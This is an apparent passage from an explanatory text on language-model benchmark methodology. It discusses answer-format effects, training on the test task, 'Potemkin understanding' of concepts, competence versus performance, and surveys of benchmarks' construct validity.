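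### Removing the answer options

Researchers who can't train a model can still compare its scores on the same questions with and without answer options. This tests whether its success depends on seeing the right answer in a list.

Some loss is inevitable, because the model can no longer guess. If a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses at random among $m$ options on the rest, its accuracy is

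$$A = k + \frac{1-k}{m}$$

A score of 80% with five options therefore corresponds to $k = 75\%$. If the model scores 75% when it has to write its own answers, lucky guesses explain the whole drop. If it scores 50%, it must also have relied on the options in some other way. It may have worked backwards from them or recognised answers that it can't produce.

Some questions don't work well without their answer options. "How would you describe Tracy?" has dozens of good answers, so the researcher has to drop it or accept many wordings. The researcher should also check that people can answer each question without the options, since some questions make sense only as a choice between them.

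A model can have a fact available in one format but not in another. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked facts through a language model's training on six kinds of task. Once a fact had appeared on one task, the researchers calculated when it should appear on the others. It appeared on time in 72.3% of cases for multiple choice, 49.7% for open questions and 31.9% for sentence completion. The options may have made it easier to guess correctly, but they did not guarantee a high rate, since a negated form of multiple choice reached only 41.9%.

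The answer format can also affect which models look best. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, a shared answer format predicted similar rankings more strongly (regression coefficient 0.275) than a shared subject did (0.138). One multiple-choice refusal test ranked models much as other multiple-choice tests did, and less like the refusal tests with written answers.

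This is weaker evidence against multiple choice than it first appears. The clearest divide was between benchmarks graded by a language model and all the others. Multiple-choice tests differed less clearly from written tests with one exact answer. A researcher who removes the options and has a language model grade the answers may therefore replace one format effect with another. Comparing a sample of the model's grades with people's would show whether it favours, say, longer answers.

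### Giving every model the same preparation

When two models are given the same test, the one trained more on that kind of test may score higher. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied this with 56 models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They call such training "training on the test task". It differs from contamination because the model needn't have seen any of the test's own questions.

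They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers began to report adding instructions and question-like text to general training data. They then fitted

$$A = \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the amount of computation used in training, $c_e$ is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and $r$ is the score from guessing. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' advantage for the same amount of computation. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems.

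Next, the researchers gave every model the same further training. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths examples. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on both tests. The older models had gained much more from the training, presumably because the newer ones had already received similar training.

On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, newer models beat older ones by only about 1 point when scored in the usual way, by the probabilities of the endings. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the endings and asked the models to choose one, the gap was 11 points. After equal preparation, it fell back to about 1 point. The endings and the knowledge needed to judge them were the same throughout, so the 11-point gap probably reflects skill at multiple choice.

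As a check, the researchers deliberately recreated the gap. They trained older models on the practice questions, and these models scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than copies without this training. Giving both groups further practice removed these advantages too.

With this method, all four copies in the two-by-two experiment would practise writing the next sentence of stories that depend on none of the facts in question before taking the final test. Suppose their scores then become 69 for irrelevant text, 71 for relevant text, 70 for irrelevant questions and 74 for relevant questions. The format effect has shrunk from 8 points to 1, so it was mostly a head start that any practice at the task could supply. The relevant facts still add 2 points as text and 4 as questions, so familiarity with the task doesn't explain their effect.

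Comparing models after equal practice isn't always appropriate. Someone who wants to use a model as it comes should care about its skill without extra training. Outsiders also can't train a closed commercial model this way. The practice has to be short enough that it doesn't overwrite what the model learned earlier.

### Stating a fact and using it

A model might give the right fact when asked but fail to apply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) named this failure after Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

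Their argument starts from why exams work for people. An interpretation $f$ of a concept labels every possible example as valid or invalid, and $f^*$ is the correct one. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to catch the error. If $F_h$ is the set of interpretations that people actually hold, a "keystone" is a smallest set of questions $S$ for which

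$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

A person who answers every question in $S$ correctly has therefore understood the concept, but a language model may not have, because its interpretation may lie outside $F_h$.

In one study, researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. They then tested whether the models could recognise examples of the concepts they had defined correctly, produce new ones, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third, but when given sides of 7 and 2, it proposed 4 for the missing side, which breaks that rule.

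The published failure rates are 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 each for producing and editing them. The first is double the actual error rate, so that guessing would give a rate of 1. The models got about 28% of those questions wrong.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical blog post, objects that the doubling makes the results look worse than they are. The post halves all three rates, but the researchers had doubled only the first, so the models did fail about 40% of the time at producing and editing examples. Its other objections are better. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a definition may not be a keystone for people either. And the researchers didn't give people the same tasks, although they claim that models fail in ways people don't.

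Mancoridis and colleagues had anticipated the first of these. They tried stricter keystones that also required up to four correct answers about examples, and found that passing them made a model only slightly more reliable on further questions. They also print mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. Neither reply makes up for the missing human scores, but a researcher studying benchmarks doesn't need those scores to see that a correct definition was a poor predictor of whether these models could use the concept.

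The models also contradicted themselves. When the researchers asked GPT-4o whether its own examples fit the concept, in about a third of cases its answer conflicted with what it had set out to write. For o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, the figure was about 2%. Yet DeepSeek-R1 failed 52% of the editing tasks, so being consistent didn't ensure that it used concepts correctly. These models all date from early 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

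The same test works for everyday facts. In the training experiment, the researcher could first ask each copy what people do about spilled food, then count how often it uses that fact in the stories. If a copy gets 900 of the 1,000 facts right but passes on only 630 of those 900 stories, missing knowledge can't explain the 30% it fails.

### What a failure can mean

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a person or system can do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Researchers measure performance and infer competence from it, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *AI Model Evaluation* explains. This inference can overestimate or underestimate competence.

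A model may fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, not the science benchmark of the same name) contains puzzles that require finding the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, reports in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that models did much better when they received the grids as rows of numbers than as images. Testing only with images would have underestimated the models' ability to find the rule. Some of the failures that Mancoridis and colleagues found may have similar causes. For example, a model could understand what a haiku is but miscount the syllables because it receives text in word pieces and never hears it.

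A model may also solve a puzzle without having the ability it is meant to test. Mitchell's group gave o3 and two other models simpler puzzles of the same kind and asked them to explain the rule. When the models produced the right grid, they gave the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The models' other rules were wrong, or fitted the examples without capturing the idea behind the puzzle.

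In the story experiment, a researcher could sort the failures by cause. The untrained model fails on 400 of the 1,000 stories. The researcher runs these 400 again with the relevant fact written into the prompt, and separately asks the model about each fact. If the model still fails on 120 stories, missing knowledge can't explain those failures, so the cause may be poor writing or losing track of the characters. It now passes on the other 280. If it can't answer the separate question for 100 of these, that points to missing knowledge. For the remaining 180 it answers correctly, so it had the fact and didn't use it. The division is approximate, because including a fact in the prompt also signals that the fact matters, as the reminders in SimpleToM did.

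Even a rough division is useful, because a hundred missing facts call for different training from 180 unused ones.

### How often do benchmarks meet these standards?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the ability the test is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. The table shows the percentage of benchmarks whose developers took each step.

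| Step | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they meant to measure | 78.2 |
| Offered evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4 |
| Compared the benchmark with others of its kind | 35.2 |
| Compared models with people | 32.4 |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2 |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0 |

The low figure for statistics matters most for small effects, because without error bars readers can't tell a real gain of 4 points from chance. The 53.4% is also generous, because it includes developers who merely argued that their design was closer to what users want. The figures are approximate, since pairs of reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately. The review stops at 2024.

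Bean and colleagues recommend measuring "the phenomenon and only the phenomenon". They note that this is difficult for common sense because a test of reasoning also depends on what the model knows. They suggest testing the necessary knowledge directly, much as the story experiment includes a separate question about each fact, and adjusting the score accordingly. They also advise checking how much the answer format affects the results, and studying errors to see whether they come from a weakness in the intended ability or from something else.

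Desai and colleagues offer a check that needs no training. It tests whether a benchmark ranks models more like tests meant to measure the same thing or more like tests of something else. When scored by accuracy, BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests. The same check could show whether HellaSwag's rankings are closer to those of other commonsense tests or those of reading tests. But like the raw correlations between commonsense scores and scores on other tasks, it doesn't control for models' general ability.

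Mitchell argues that AI researchers rarely test rival explanations the way psychologists do, and proposes six principles for improvement, including designing control experiments, varying the test items, and being curious about how a system reaches its answers. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar set of six, which also includes separating performance from competence and valuing negative results.

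One of Mitchell's examples shows how long such testing can take. In 2007, psychologists reported that babies preferred a puppet that had helped another climb a hill to one that had pushed it down. In 2012, a second team noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only when it had been helped. When they made it bounce in both scenes, the preference disappeared. The first team's lead author replied in 2015 that the new scenes had made the climber's goal harder to recognise. In 2024, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.
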